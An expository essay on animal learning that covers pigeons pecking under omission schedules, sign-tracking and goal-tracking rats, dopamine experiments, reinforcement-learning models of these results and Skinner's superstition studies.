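The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability and maps zero to one half. The number μ (mu) sets how strongly the bird favors the better-supported action. The number ω (omega), between 0 and 1, is the weight of the Pavlovian response. If ω is 0, the bird follows what it has learned about its actions, and if ω is 1, only the pull toward the light affects its choice.

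The problem can appear after a single trial. Suppose that μ is 5, η is 0.1, and the bird withholds its first peck and gets food. Then v and q_N both rise to 0.1, while q_G stays at 0. If ω is 0.2, the probability of withholding on the next trial rises from 0.50 to σ(5 × [0.08 − 0.02]) = σ(0.3), or about 0.57. If ω is 0.8, it falls to σ(5 × [0.02 − 0.08]) = σ(−0.3), or about 0.43, so the reward for withholding has made the next peck more likely.

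With enough practice, q_N approaches 1 and q_G approaches 0. The bird gets food exactly when it withholds, so v settles at the probability of withholding, which we can call p. Putting these values into the choice rule gives an equation with p on both sides:

p = σ(μ[(1 − ω) − ωp])

For μ = 5 and ω = 0.2, this becomes p = σ(4 − p). The solution is about 0.95, since σ(3.05) ≈ 0.95, so the bird ends up withholding on about 95 percent of trials. For ω = 0.8, the equation is p = σ(1 − 4p), and the solution is about 0.38. The table gives the solutions for several weights.

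| ω | Push toward withholding, 1 − ω | Pull toward pecking, ωp | Share of trials on which the bird withholds and eats, p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.99 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.69 |
| 2/3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

*All rows use μ = 5.*

When ω is 2/3, the bird withholds on half the trials whatever the value of μ. If p is 1/2, the push toward withholding is 1/3 and the pull toward pecking is 2/3 × 1/2, also 1/3. They cancel, so the probability of withholding is σ(μ × 0), or 1/2. No other value of p solves the equation, because a higher p strengthens the pull toward pecking and so makes withholding less likely.

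A more decisive bird can get food less often. With ω at 0.8, raising μ from 5 to 20 lowers the share of trials with food from 0.38 to about 0.30, because the larger μ makes the bird follow its stronger tendency more consistently, and here that tendency is to peck.

The bird with ω = 0.8 predicts reward accurately. It correctly values withholding at 1 and pecking at 0, and when the light comes on, it expects food on 38 percent of trials, which is how often food arrives. The fault is in the term ωv, a fixed link that turns predicted reward into approach regardless of what approach achieves. The raccoon model in which β favored rubbing had a similar structure, but its bias multiplied the value of rubbing itself, whereas the pigeon assigns no value to pecking. The pigeon pecks because it expects food when the light comes on, and it expects food only because it held back on some earlier trials.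 A standard actor-critic corresponds to ω = 0, and this model does not show whether real AI systems contain anything like the extra term.

An animal can be drawn to the light without any part of it wanting something different from the rest. Animals will press a lever just to turn on a light they have learned to associate with food, so a cue can also be a goal of instrumental action. On Dayan and colleagues' account, the Pavlovian and instrumental systems assign the same values, but the Pavlovian system can act on them in only a few fixed ways, mainly by moving closer or moving away.

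They also simulated an agent crossing an 8-by-12 grid to reach food. A light associated with food was elsewhere on the grid. The agent already knew the best route to the food, and it went there when ω was small. When ω was intermediate, the light attracted it from some starting squares but not from others. When ω was large, it headed for the light from almost anywhere.

### What the model leaves open

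Dayan and colleagues call their formula "one simple version" of the competition and concede that they had to choose many details with little data to guide them. They made pecking the Pavlovian response because pigeons peck at food, not because the learning rules require it. In the grid simulation, the light and the food count equally, but the relative size of the two influences is "rather arbitrary." The simulated agent also takes the most efficient route to the light, which is more sensible than what Köhler's dogs did at the fence.

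The model's largest gap is that it does not explain the value of ω, and changing ω can produce anything from almost no pecking to pecking on three-quarters of trials. The model behaves like Sanabria's pigeons when ω is 0.2 and like Schwartz's, or worse, when ω is 0.8, so neither result could count against it. It is best taken as a proof that an animal can learn correct values and still make bad choices. Dayan and colleagues expect ω to be fairly high in nature, where approaching signs of food usually works, and suggest that experience might lower it when approach keeps failing.

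The equations do not produce drift either. A simulated bird with a high ω has no early period of good performance, unlike the Brelands' pigs. Dayan and colleagues suggest an explanation, which they did not simulate. Early in training, an animal may plan, so it can foresee that rooting at the coin will delay its food and avoid doing it. With practice, control passes to habit, which relies on stored values and does not look ahead. The learned preference and the Pavlovian urge then compete only on strength, and the urge wins more often.

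This would explain why practice made the animals worse even though they had learned the task. Experimenters could test this explanation in rats, because damage to certain parts of a rat's brain shifts the balance between planning and habit. Damage that favors planning should reduce the misbehavior. The raccoon that clutched its coin as soon as the box appeared fits this explanation less well, since it had not yet had time to form a habit of using the box.

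### The same bias in people

People also find it harder to earn a reward by doing nothing. Guitart-Masip, Huys and colleagues (2012), in *Go and no-go learning in reward and punishment*, tested 47 adults aged 18 to 35 with four abstract images. After each image, a circle appeared on one side of the screen, and participants could press a button to indicate the side or do nothing. They could win £1 by pressing for one image and by doing nothing for another. The other two images offered no chance to win, but participants could avoid losing £1 by pressing for one and by doing nothing for the other. Nobody told them which image was which. A correct choice brought the better outcome 80 percent of the time and a wrong one 20 percent, and each image appeared 60 times.

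Participants learned about equally well from wins and losses overall, but they were better at learning to press when they could win than when they could only avoid losing, and better at learning not to press when the aim was to avoid a loss. Both differences were statistically significant (t = 4.85 and t = 5.08, each with p < 0.001). Only 26 of the 47 participants met the experimenters' standard for mastering all four images, which included 80 percent correct in the second half of the experiment. Two participants almost never held back when doing so would have won them money, although they chose correctly more than 80 percent of the time with each of the other three images.

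Guitart-Masip and colleagues compared six models of these choices. The best one combined ordinary learning from reward with a constant tendency to press and a term proportional to the expected value of the image. This last term is the counterpart of ωv. As a person learns to earn money by holding back, the image comes to predict money, which makes the person more likely to press. An image that predicts losses discourages pressing. A model in which people were instead unequally sensitive to wins and losses did not account for the pattern. Dayan was one of the researchers, so this is not an independent test of the theory, but it did compare the model with alternatives using real people's choices.

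Pressing a button is not obviously a form of approach, and predicted reward might just make people more active. *Disentangling the Roles of Approach, Activation and Valence* (Huys, Cools and colleagues, 2011) separated approach from general activity in a game with 46 participants. In one part, players collected good mushrooms by moving a cursor onto them. In another, they had to act to throw away bad ones, either by moving the cursor away or by releasing a button. The experimenters then placed the mushrooms in front of images that players had previously seen paired with gains or losses of up to €1. An image associated with gains made players more likely to collect a mushroom and less likely to throw one away, and an image associated with losses did the reverse. If predicted reward merely increased activity, it would have made both actions more likely.

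## Sign-tracking and goal-tracking in rats

A pigeon that pecks the key in an ordinary chamber is already close to its food. In 1974 Eliot Hearst and Herbert Jenkins, one of the discoverers of autoshaping, put pigeons in a long box with the key several feet from the food tray. They lit the key, then offered grain for a few seconds whatever the bird did. A bird that waited at the tray could have eaten for the whole time the grain was available. Instead, the pigeons ran to the lit key and pecked it, and often missed much of the grain because they got back late.

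The birds lost the food because they were in the wrong place, not because a rule canceled it, as in the omission schedule. The distance also weakens the idea that accidental reward explains the pecking, because a bird in the long box never eats directly after a peck. Hearst and Jenkins called the behavior sign-tracking, since the animal approaches the sign that food is coming. An animal that goes to the place where the food will arrive is goal-tracking.

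Whether an animal sign-tracks or goal-tracks depends on its species and on the signal. Boakes reported in 1977 that pigeons in a long box approached the feeder only after considerable training. Crowell and colleagues found in 1981 that rats mostly went to the feeder when the signal was a lit key. Many rats approach a lever that slides out of the wall, but they go to the food when the signal is a sound. Roughley and Killcross (2019), in *Differential involvement of dopamine receptor subtypes*, used this difference to get sign-tracking from some rats with a lever and goal-tracking from others with a click, which gives the animal nothing to approach.

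### Rats bred to differ

Given the same lever, some rats go to it and others go to the food tray. In *A selective role for dopamine in stimulus–reward learning*, Flagel, Clark and colleagues (2011) studied this difference in two lines of rats bred for about 20 generations for high or low activity in an unfamiliar place. Rats from the active line reliably become sign-trackers, and rats from the inactive line become goal-trackers.

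On each trial, a lit lever came out of the wall beside the tray and withdrew after 8 seconds. A banana-flavored pellet then dropped into the tray, whatever the rat had done. Each rat had 12 sessions of 25 trials. The active rats learned to hurry to the lever and handle it. The inactive rats learned to put their heads into the tray when the lever appeared. Other rats got levers and pellets at unrelated times and learned neither response, so both responses depend on the lever's link to food.

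The experiment is useful because the same signal, which predicted food perfectly for every rat, produced two quite different responses. It is not a case of misbehavior in the Brelands' sense, because sign-tracking did not lose the rats any food. The pellet stayed in the tray until they came for it.

Flagel and colleagues argue that both lines learned the prediction equally well, and their later conclusions depend on this. They found no significant difference between how fast lever contacts increased in one line and how fast tray contacts increased in the other (p = 0.08), or between the lines in how quickly the rats reached their preferred object (p = 0.34). But with ten rats in each line, the tests could have missed a real difference, and the first result was fairly close to significance.

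The lines did differ in how much they wanted the lever itself. After training, Flagel and colleagues stopped giving food and put the lever between two holes. A nose poke into one hole brought the lever out for 2 seconds, and a poke into the other did nothing. Both lines preferred the hole that produced the lever, but this preference was stronger in the sign-trackers. They would work for the lever alone, like the animals that press a lever just to see a light.

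### A dopamine signal that moved in one group

Flagel and colleagues also measured dopamine, using fine electrodes in the nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the brain that helps turn reward into action. They recorded from five rats of each line over six sessions. In the sign-trackers, the burst of dopamine in response to the lever grew while the burst in response to the pellet shrank. Schultz and colleagues had seen the same shift in monkeys, and the prediction error δ shifts the same way in the example of the light before food.

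The shift did not happen in the goal-trackers. The lever and the pellet both kept producing a dopamine response, and the two responses did not diverge with training. But these rats plainly expected the pellet, because they went to the tray to wait for it. If dopamine signals how surprising a reward is, the response to an expected pellet should have faded. The same contrast appeared in six sign-trackers and five goal-trackers that had not been selectively bred, so it is not limited to the two bred lines.

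A drug experiment tested whether the rats needed dopamine to learn. Before each of the first seven sessions, some rats of each line got an injection of flupenthixol, which blocks dopamine receptors, and others got salt water. The drug suppressed both responses while it was active. In the eighth session, without the drug, the goal-trackers went to the tray about as readily as rats that had never had it, so they must have learned during the earlier sessions that the lever meant food. The sign-trackers still didn't approach the lever, and they had not become goal-trackers either.

 

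In the drug test, 38 rats got the drug and 20 did not. The recordings are weaker evidence because they come from a handful of animals and one brain region, and Flagel and colleagues concede that goal-trackers might have an error signal in another region. But the drug reached the whole brain, so the result suggests that rats can learn goal-tracking without normal dopamine signaling anywhere in the brain.

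### A planner mixed with a learner of cue values

Lesaint, Sigaud and colleagues (2014), in *Modelling Individual Differences in the Form of Pavlovian Conditioned Approach Responses*, built a model of these rats in which two systems learn the same task. One is a planner, which learns what each action leads to and works out the best route to food. The other learns a separate value for each object, such as the lever or the tray, whereas a standard critic learns a value for the whole situation. The simulated pigeons with weights of 0.9 and 0.2 came from a version of this model.

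When the lever appears, the simulated rat can go to the lever, go to the tray or explore. The planner gives each action a an advantage:

A(a) = Q(a) − (the largest Q available)

The object learner updates only the object c that the rat is attending to:

V(c) ← V(c) + αδ, where δ = r + γV(c′) − V(c)

The model then adds the two together:

P(a) = (1 − ω)A(a) + ωV(c)

- Q(a) is the discounted reward that the planner expects from action a.
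- c′ is the most valuable object that the rat could attend to next.
- ω is the weight of the object learner, between 0 and 1.
- P(a) is the combined strength of the action. Stronger actions are more likely.

A simplified version of one choice shows how the mixture works. Let food be worth 1 and γ be 0.8. The route through the tray reaches the food after two discounted steps, so the planner values it at 0.8² = 0.64. The route through the lever takes one more step, so it is worth 0.8³ = 0.512. The tray's advantage is 0 and the lever's is −0.128, so a pure planner would favor the tray.

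For the object learner, suppose attending to either object just before food pulls its value toward 0.8. The lever is present only when food is coming, so its value reaches 0.8 and stays there. The tray is always present, and between trials the rat sometimes looks into it and finds nothing. Lesaint and colleagues represent this by cutting the tray's value between trials, by 20 percent in one set of simulations. With a learning rate of 0.2, the tray's value rises from 0.36 to 0.44 when food comes and falls back to 0.36 before the next trial. The lever ends up with the higher value even though the food is in the tray.

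The table omits exploring, and the probability of each action is proportional to e^(P/0.09). The weights and the value 0.09 come from the simulations in which Lesaint and colleagues varied only ω between groups.

| Simulated group | ω | Planner's push toward the tray | Object learner's pull toward the lever | Chance of choosing the lever over the tray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-trackers | 0.05 | 0.122 | 0.022 | 25% |
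| Intermediate rats | 0.375 | 0.080 | 0.165 | 72% |
| Sign-trackers | 0.5 | 0.064 | 0.220 | 85% |

The same arithmetic explains the dopamine recordings, if dopamine signals the object learner's δ. A sign-tracker attends to the lever, whose value settles, so the error at the food disappears and only the lever's unpredictable arrival still produces one. A goal-tracker attends to the tray. On each trial the food is better than the tray's marked-down value predicts, by 0.8 − 0.36 = 0.44 in the example, and this error never goes away. The drug results also fit, because blocking dopamine shrinks δ and stops the object learner, but the planner keeps learning because it doesn't use δ. The model also assumes that the drug makes choices more random, which hides what the planner has learned until the drug wears off.

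Lesaint and colleagues tested versions of their model with parts removed or replaced. When they replaced the object learner with a standard one that values whole situations, no weighting of the two systems produced sign-tracking, because both learned the same values and favored the tray. A version with a fixed bonus for approaching the lever, based on Dayan and colleagues' model of a pigeon, produced both sign-trackers and goal-trackers but not their dopamine patterns. Versions without a planner did not reproduce the drug's effects.

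The fit is impressive for a model whose settings came from the approach behavior alone, but the designers knew all of these results when they chose its parts. The model also wrongly predicts that goal-tracking rises when experimenters inject the drug into the nucleus accumbens of trained rats. In the experiment, sign-tracking fell and goal-tracking stayed about the same. The error arises because a simulated rat that gives up one action has to pick another and can't sit still as a real rat can.

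Regardless of its fitted parameter values, the model predicts that shorter gaps between trials will produce more goal-tracking and a smaller dopamine response to food in goal-trackers, because the rats have less time to find the tray empty. Earlier experiments had found that short gaps weaken sign-tracking. Removing the tray between trials should eliminate the goal-trackers' dopamine response to food.

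### The same split in people

In 2020 Daniel Schad and colleagues looked for sign-trackers and goal-trackers among 129 men. They tracked the men's eyes while cues predicted outcomes that appeared elsewhere, and classed the men by whether they looked more at the cue or at the place where the outcome would appear. Brain scans showed a reward prediction error signal in the sign-trackers that the researchers could not detect in the goal-trackers. The goal-trackers had a stronger signal for state prediction error, which measures surprise about what happens regardless of how good it is. A planner needs this kind of error to learn which events lead to which others.

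This matches Lesaint's division of labor, in a species where nobody had bred the two types. But looking at something takes much less effort than running across a box, and because the scanner measures blood flow, the study provides little direct evidence about dopamine. *Reduced Pavlovian Value Updating Alters Decision-Making in Sign-Trackers* then tested whether the difference affects choices. Its 60 participants first learned what certain cues predicted, then learned which actions paid, and finally chose actions while the cues, now irrelevant, were in view. The sign-trackers revised the values of cues less.

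### Does dopamine teach, or does it attract?

Flagel and colleagues concluded that dopamine gives a cue incentive salience, which makes the cue attractive and wanted in its own right, rather than acting as a universal teaching signal. *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty*, a review of animal and human research, supports this view. It cites experiments in which researchers used light to silence dopamine neurons while the cue was present. The rats failed to acquire sign-tracking but still showed goal-tracking.

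That result doesn't decide the matter, because Lesaint's model also predicts it: silencing the neurons would remove the δ that teaches the object learner. *Sign Tracking and Goal Tracking Are Characterized by Distinct Patterns* interprets Flagel's data as showing that sign-trackers use dopamine as a teaching signal and goal-trackers don't. It also recorded single neurons in the nucleus accumbens, and their response to reward dropped in sign-trackers, even within the first session, but not in goal-trackers.

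In an experiment that Dudhabhate and Costa describe in their 2026 history, activating dopamine neurons let rats learn about a cue despite blocking, which also supports the teaching account. A third position questions whether dopamine teaches only value. *The curious case of dopaminergic prediction errors* (2025) reviews dopamine's role in learning "associative information beyond value", such as which reward a cue predicts. If dopamine helps with that kind of learning, a single number for how much better or worse an outcome was than expected doesn't fully describe the signal.

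There is strong evidence that dopamine matters more for learning to sign-track than for learning to goal-track. The evidence is much weaker on whether dopamine changes a cue's value or its attractiveness. In Lesaint's model these are the same thing, since the object's learned value draws the rat. But they can differ when an animal's needs change, because a stored value should stay the same until new experience corrects it, whereas attraction might change at once.

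### A hated lever becomes attractive

Some results suggest that sign-tracking depends on stored values. *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation* found that rats kept approaching the lever after the reward, sugar water, was devalued, but visited the food site less. None of the rats was a pure sign-tracker. *Impacts of inter-trial interval duration on a computational model* lists other studies with similar findings but notes that Derman and colleagues have contested them.

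Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, found the opposite in 12 rats. A lever came out of the wall with a sound, and a tube then squirted salt water into the rat's mouth. The water was about three times as salty as the sea, and the rats found it disgusting. A second lever, on the opposite wall, preceded sugar water, and a third preceded nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats nibbled the sugar lever and turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the far wall.

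The experimenters then injected the rats with two drugs that make the body act as if it badly lacks salt, a state the rats had never experienced. The next day, they presented the levers without any liquid. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats approached, sniffed and nibbled it, and they pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day, even though they had always found such salty water disgusting. Their behavior toward the other two levers did not change. Several days later, when their salt balance had recovered, the rats lost most of their interest in the salt lever, though they had not tasted the strong solution since the day of the test.

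Most of the rats had earlier taken an ordinary sign-tracking test, and those classed as goal-trackers changed as completely as the sign-trackers. This is a problem for Lesaint's model, because its object learner would have stored a negative value for the salt lever, and nothing in the new state would have corrected that value before the lever appeared. Lesaint and colleagues list such instant shifts among the results their model can't yet explain.

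*Quantifying Individual Variation in the Propensity to Attribute Incentive Salience* proposes that a cue's pull is its learned value multiplied by the animal's need. Simple multiplication by a positive number can't explain the salt result either, because a negative value would only become more negative. Robinson and Berridge use a formula that adds the effect of need instead:

value of the cue now = r + log κ + γV(s′)

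Here r is the learned value of what the cue predicts, and κ (kappa) represents the current state of the body and brain. When κ is 1, its natural logarithm is 0 and the learned value is unchanged. If r is −2, κ rises to 20, and nothing of value comes later, then the value becomes −2 + ln 20, or about +1, and the lever attracts the rat.

The formula describes the reversal but doesn't by itself explain why the rats' response to only one lever changed. Adding 3 to the value of every cue would have made the third lever attractive too, but the rats kept ignoring it. The increase has to apply only to cues for salt, so the rats must have learned both that the salt lever meant salt and that it meant something bad.

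### Rats that had to taste first

Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine describe an experiment in which rats failed to make a similar adjustment. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. The experimenters then made them thirsty instead of hungry and disconnected both devices. The rats pressed the lever no more than they pulled the chain, although only the lever had delivered anything to drink.

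Other rats had earlier received free sugar water and pellets while thirsty, with no lever or chain present. When tested thirsty, they pressed the lever much more than they pulled the chain. Dickinson and Balleine call this incentive learning. The rats had to experience how good sugar water is when they are thirsty before its value could guide their actions.

So rats with a new need for salt acted as though they knew what would satisfy it, and rats with a thirst they had not connected to sugar water did not. The experiments differed in procedure as well as in the need involved. In the salt experiment, the cue required no action and the taste arrived as soon as the lever withdrew, while in the sugar-water experiment the rats had to perform an action and then walk to the liquid. Wassum, Ostlund and Balleine (2011), in *Differential dependence of Pavlovian incentive motivation and instrumental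 incentive learning processes*, add that the two kinds of motivation depend differently on dopamine.

### Two explanations

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain to inform AI safety work, explains both results by dividing the brain's learned predictions into two kinds. The first is a general estimate of how well things are going, which he compares to the critic in an actor-critic system. The second kind predicts specific bodily events, such as a salty taste or nausea. Both kinds feed into a fixed, inborn system in the hypothalamus and brainstem, which also monitors the state of the body.

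On this account, the lever in the salt experiment produces the same prediction, that salt is coming, before and after the injections. The injections change how the fixed system responds to that prediction. The system has an inborn rule that salt is good for an animal that lacks it, so the lever becomes attractive without any learning. A general estimate could not support this change, because it combines salt, sugar and pain into one number. That number would show only that the lever led to something bad, and a rule about salt could not be applied to it because the number doesn't show whether salt was involved.

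Byrnes argues that Dickinson and Balleine's thirsty rats also had such a rule about water, but lacked the specific prediction when they needed it. He proposes that specific predictions fade over even a few seconds or steps, while the general estimate extends to much earlier steps. On his account, the rat at the lever had only the general estimate, which it had learned while hungry.

The best evidence for this comes from Balleine's 1992 study, in which rats had to press a lever and then push open a flap to eat. Rats trained hungry and tested full pressed the lever often but did not go through the flap. Rats trained full and tested hungry pressed slowly but went through the flap frequently. The change in hunger immediately affected the flap response, which was closer to the food, but hardly affected lever pressing. Both actions are learned, so the difference can't simply be between Pavlovian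 and instrumental behavior. The smell of food at the flap might have explained the result, but a 1995 follow-up tested distance more carefully and found the same pattern.

In an older experiment, salt-deprived rats pressed a lever more without first tasting salt while deprived, which looks like a counterexample. In 1983, Dickinson and Nicholas tested this effect with rats for which pressing had brought either salt water or plain water, while the other liquid came without pressing. Both groups pressed equally when salt-deprived, so the increase didn't depend on the lever having brought salt. Byrnes suggests that the cage itself made the rats expect salt, and that the excitement led them to press because there was little else to do.

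Byrnes admits that other explanations are possible. The difference between salt and thirst might matter as well as the delay. The rats may also have been slightly short of salt at times while growing up, and learned from their ordinary food that salt tastes good when they are short of it. In that case, the salt result would be an example of generalizing from experience.

Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, agree that a stored value is not enough, but they propose a richer prediction, in which the lever evokes a representation of the outcome's saltiness and the brain works out what saltiness is worth in the body's present state. They call this model-based because the animal predicts an event and then evaluates it, though it doesn't need to plan a route to anything. In the simplest version, the cue activates some of the brain regions that the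 taste would activate. The rat doesn't mistake the lever for salt, just as Timberlake's hungry rats did not try to eat the rat that signaled food.

Cues sometimes keep their appeal after the reward has lost its value. Dayan and Berridge suggest that this happens because long training makes the representation of the reward less specific. A cue that once predicted watermelon might come to predict only something tasty, so an illness caused by watermelon would not reduce the cue's appeal. For learned actions, they suggest that the planner relies on memories of how good an outcome was, which would explain why thirsty rats had to taste the sugar water first.

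One finding they cite favors the richer prediction. Blocking weakens if the experimenter switches to a different food of equal value when adding the second cue. A learner that tracked only value would not detect the switch. Byrnes could reply that different foods produce different bodily predictions, so the finding does not rule out his account.

An experiment that changed the value of an outcome unrelated to any innate need would distinguish the two more clearly. Byrnes's fixed system has no rule for such an outcome and could not revalue it, whereas an animal with a detailed representation might still adjust. Experiments on learned aversions come close to this test, since rats can turn against a food after illness follows a cue for it, even when the food is absent. But nausea is one of the specific predictions in Byrnes's model, so those experiments don't settle the question either.

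## Superstitious behavior in pigeons fed on a timer

Pigeons also pick up odd habits when no light or lever signals their food. In the 1940s, Skinner fed hungry pigeons at fixed intervals, regardless of what they did, and most of them began to repeat some act that had no effect on the food. Psychologists call such behavior superstitious and still disagree about what causes it.

### Skinner's explanation

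*'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (Skinner, 1948) describes eight birds kept at 75 percent of their normal weight. A timer opened the feeder for 5 seconds at a time, usually every 15 seconds. Six birds developed habits so distinct that two observers agreed perfectly when counting them. One bird turned counterclockwise two or three times between feedings. Another pushed its head into an upper corner of the cage, and a third tossed its head as if lifting an invisible bar. Two swung their heads and bodies like pendulums, and one made brushing movements toward the floor without touching it. None of these habits was noticeable before the regular feeding began.

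Skinner explained these habits as accidental reinforcement. A bird does more of whatever it was doing when the feeder opened, so it is more likely to be doing the same thing when the feeder opens again.

A simple model shows how a chance pairing of an act with food could grow into a habit. Suppose a pigeon has two acts, turning and bobbing, each with a strength of 1, and performs them in proportion to their strengths. Each feeding adds 1 to the strength of the act in progress. If the bird is turning at the first feeding, turning then has two-thirds of the total strength, so the bird has a two-thirds chance of turning at the second. Each further feeding during a turn raises the chance, first to three-quarters and then to four-fifths. The chance that the bird is turning at the second, third and fourth feedings is therefore 2/3 × 3/4 × 4/5, or 40 percent, compared with 12.5 percent if food had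 no effect. A second, identical bird is just as likely to develop a habit of bobbing. Accidental reinforcement should therefore give similar birds different habits, as Skinner reported.

Skinner's most striking bird, fed once a minute, began with a sharp turn of the head to the left, which grew over many hours into a hop from the right foot to the left. When he withheld the food, the bird hopped more than 10,000 times before it almost stopped hopping, and it started again when the food came back. He then withheld the food until the hopping died out a second time. When feeding resumed, the bird walked around the cage instead and never hopped again. The walking could easily have arisen by accident too, if that was how the hop arose.

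Skinner's report is influential but short on detail. Steele (2019), in *Superstition Experiment (Staddon and Simmelhag 1971)*, complains that it omits the number of sessions, how Skinner identified each response, and how closely food followed the different acts. Skinner's explanation depends on the last of these, because an act that usually ends well before the food arrives gets little accidental reinforcement.

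### What the birds did second by second

*The "Superstition" Experiment* (Staddon and Simmelhag, 1971) supplied the missing record of what pigeons do between feedings. Simmelhag pressed buttons to log 16 kinds of behavior in four pigeons throughout the interval between deliveries of free food. In some sessions food came every 12 seconds, and in others it came at irregular intervals that averaged 8 seconds. Each bird had between 72 and 137 of these sessions.

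On the 12-second schedule, all four birds came to peck at the wall around the feeder just before food. They began 6 to 8 seconds after the last feeding and usually continued until the next one. Earlier in the interval they circled, flapped their wings, pecked at the floor or moved along the wall, and these activities varied more from bird to bird. Each bird settled into a fixed order of activities and might skip one, but it never did one out of turn.

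How the pecking began is the strongest evidence against Skinner's explanation. In the first few sessions, three of the four birds spent most of their time with their heads in the feeder opening, so food followed this act more often than any other. Accidental reinforcement should have strengthened it, but the birds abruptly stopped and pecked instead. Steele notes that one untrained pigeon had its head in the feeder more than 90 percent of the time during the last 2 seconds before food for seven sessions. In the eighth it switched to pecking, which it had not done in any earlier session. In the two-act model, an act with no strength can never gain any, because the bird never does it and so food never follows it.

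The pecking also followed the likelihood of food quite closely. On the irregular schedule, a bird that had waited more than 13 seconds would not be fed until 21 seconds had passed. Two birds pecked slightly less during part of this gap, and one of them briefly went back to circling.

Staddon and Simmelhag therefore compared the pecking to a Pavlovian response in which the passage of time takes the place of a light. They noted that it resembled the behavior of the Brelands' animals and of pigeons that peck even when doing so loses them food. When they made food depend on pecking a key, the birds' overall pattern of behavior hardly changed, which suggested that the requirement mainly determined where they pecked. The earlier activities looked more like the heavy drinking of rats fed at intervals, which also occurs when food is unlikely to come soon. But they conceded that treating time as a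 substitute for food could not explain every habit, since other laboratories had seen birds spend long periods on activities other than pecking.

### Pieces of a feeding pattern

Timberlake and Lucas (1985) found almost no pecking when they fed pigeons every 15 seconds. If pigeons simply peck when they expect food, these birds should have pecked too. *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior* reports nine experiments in which most of the birds behaved very similarly. After eating, a bird often circled away from the feeder, then came back to the feeder wall, where it stepped from side to side, bobbed its head, swung its neck, scratched with its feet and bumped the wall with its breast. In the first experiment, this behavior appeared within two sessions.

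| | Skinner | Staddon and Simmelhag | Timberlake and Lucas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time between feedings | Usually 15 seconds | 12 seconds, or 8 on average | Usually 15 seconds |
| Time to eat | 5 seconds | 2 seconds | Usually 3 seconds |
| Sessions with free food | Not reported | 72 to 137 per bird | Usually 20 |
| Main behavior before food | A different habit in most birds | Pecking the feeder wall | Stepping, bobbing and bumping at the feeder wall |

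Several of the experiments tested whether accidental reward was responsible. Timberlake and Lucas trained two pigeons to peck the wall and two to turn in circles, gradually extending the time between rewards to 15 seconds. They then delivered food regardless of what the birds did. Each bird was still performing its trained act often, so food should have kept arriving during the act and, if accidental reward were responsible, maintained it. Instead, both acts declined rapidly and the usual behavior at the wall replaced them, although the birds trained to turn kept moving around somewhat more. In another experiment, birds received no food for 12 sessions, until they stood almost motionless. When food returned, they resumed the same behavior at the wall, whereas Skinner's hopping bird had picked up a new behavior.

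Four other pigeons lost their next feeding if they were near the feeder wall more than a few seconds after eating. All four still began stepping and bobbing along the wall. One soon learned to stand away from it and two gradually spent less time there, but the fourth continued. The behavior was therefore less persistent than some pigeons' pecking at a lit key. Accidental reward can't explain why it appeared, though, because the birds were never fed at the end of an interval in which they had gone to the wall after those first few seconds.

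The position of the feeder changed the behavior in a way that links it to foraging. When Timberlake and Lucas put the feeder in the middle of the floor, two of four birds walked around it with their heads down, much as pigeons search the ground for scattered grain. The other two still bobbed at times at a wall with no food in it. Timberlake and Lucas concluded that the appetitive structure view, in which food brings out inherited feeding behavior, applies to pigeons as well as rats. This view explains the circling well, but they admit that they don't know what the stepping and bumping would do for a pigeon in the wild.

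Timberlake and Lucas suspect that Skinner's six habits were mostly parts of this one pattern. An observer looking for individual quirks could easily record circling in one bird and a swinging neck in another, especially early in training. The difference from Staddon and Simmelhag's results is harder to explain. Long training is a better explanation than the breed of pigeon, which Timberlake and Lucas suggest matters. When they gave four pigeons 50 sessions, two began to peck the wall, though on only about 20 percent of observations. The four birds Simmelhag watched on free food were White Carneaux, the same breed Timberlake and Lucas mostly used.

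Comparisons between species also favor an inherited pattern. *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules* (Ingvarsson and Fernandez, 2022) reviews an experiment in which ring-necked doves, close relatives of pigeons, behaved much like pigeons when they received food regardless of what they did. Chickens on the same schedules did almost nothing but scratch and peck at the floor. The Brelands had allowed that accidental reinforcement might explain their dancing chicken, but that explanation is unnecessary if chickens in general scratch while they wait for food.

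### Trained acts that outlast the reward

Even if accidental rewards don't create habits, they might maintain a habit that real rewards have established. In 1970 Allen Neuringer rewarded untrained pigeons for their first three pecks at a key, then gave them food regardless of whether they pecked, and they kept pecking. FORRT's replication database entry, *Superstitious Key Pecking After Three Peck‐Produced Reinforcements*, lists a successful replication by other researchers in 1989.

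Ingvarsson and Fernandez object that such experiments often used lit keys, which can attract pecks through autoshaping alone. They add that in many similar experiments pecking fell after food became free, often almost to zero. Eldridge, Pear and colleagues (1988), in *Effects of prior response-contingent reinforcement on superstitious behavior*, interpret much the same literature more favorably, concluding that a trained response typically continues at a reduced rate.

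Eldridge and colleagues ran an experiment without lit keys. Cameras tracked the heads of three untrained pigeons as they moved around a chamber. When food came every 15 seconds regardless of what the birds did, all three stayed mostly near the feeder wall and behaved as Timberlake and Lucas had described. The researchers then made food depend on an arbitrary act that none of the birds had done before, which was raising the head into an invisible sphere, 3 centimeters across, toward the back of the chamber. Finally, for 20 to 33 sessions, food no longer depended on behavior.

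The trained act partly survived. After eating, the birds tended to head toward the place where the sphere had been, then return to the feeder wall several seconds before the next meal. Two birds did this reliably, but the third had almost stopped by the 18th session and only partly recovered the habit later. Eldridge and colleagues suggest that food rewarded the whole sequence, including the useless trip at its start, because the birds regularly went to the feeder after it and then got food.

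This is better evidence for accidental credit than the experiments with lit keys, since no inherited feeding pattern would send a pigeon to an invisible point in the air. But the study had only three birds, and the apparatus was still set to click whenever a bird touched the sphere. During training, that click had come just before food, so it may have become rewarding in itself and helped keep the birds returning to the sphere.

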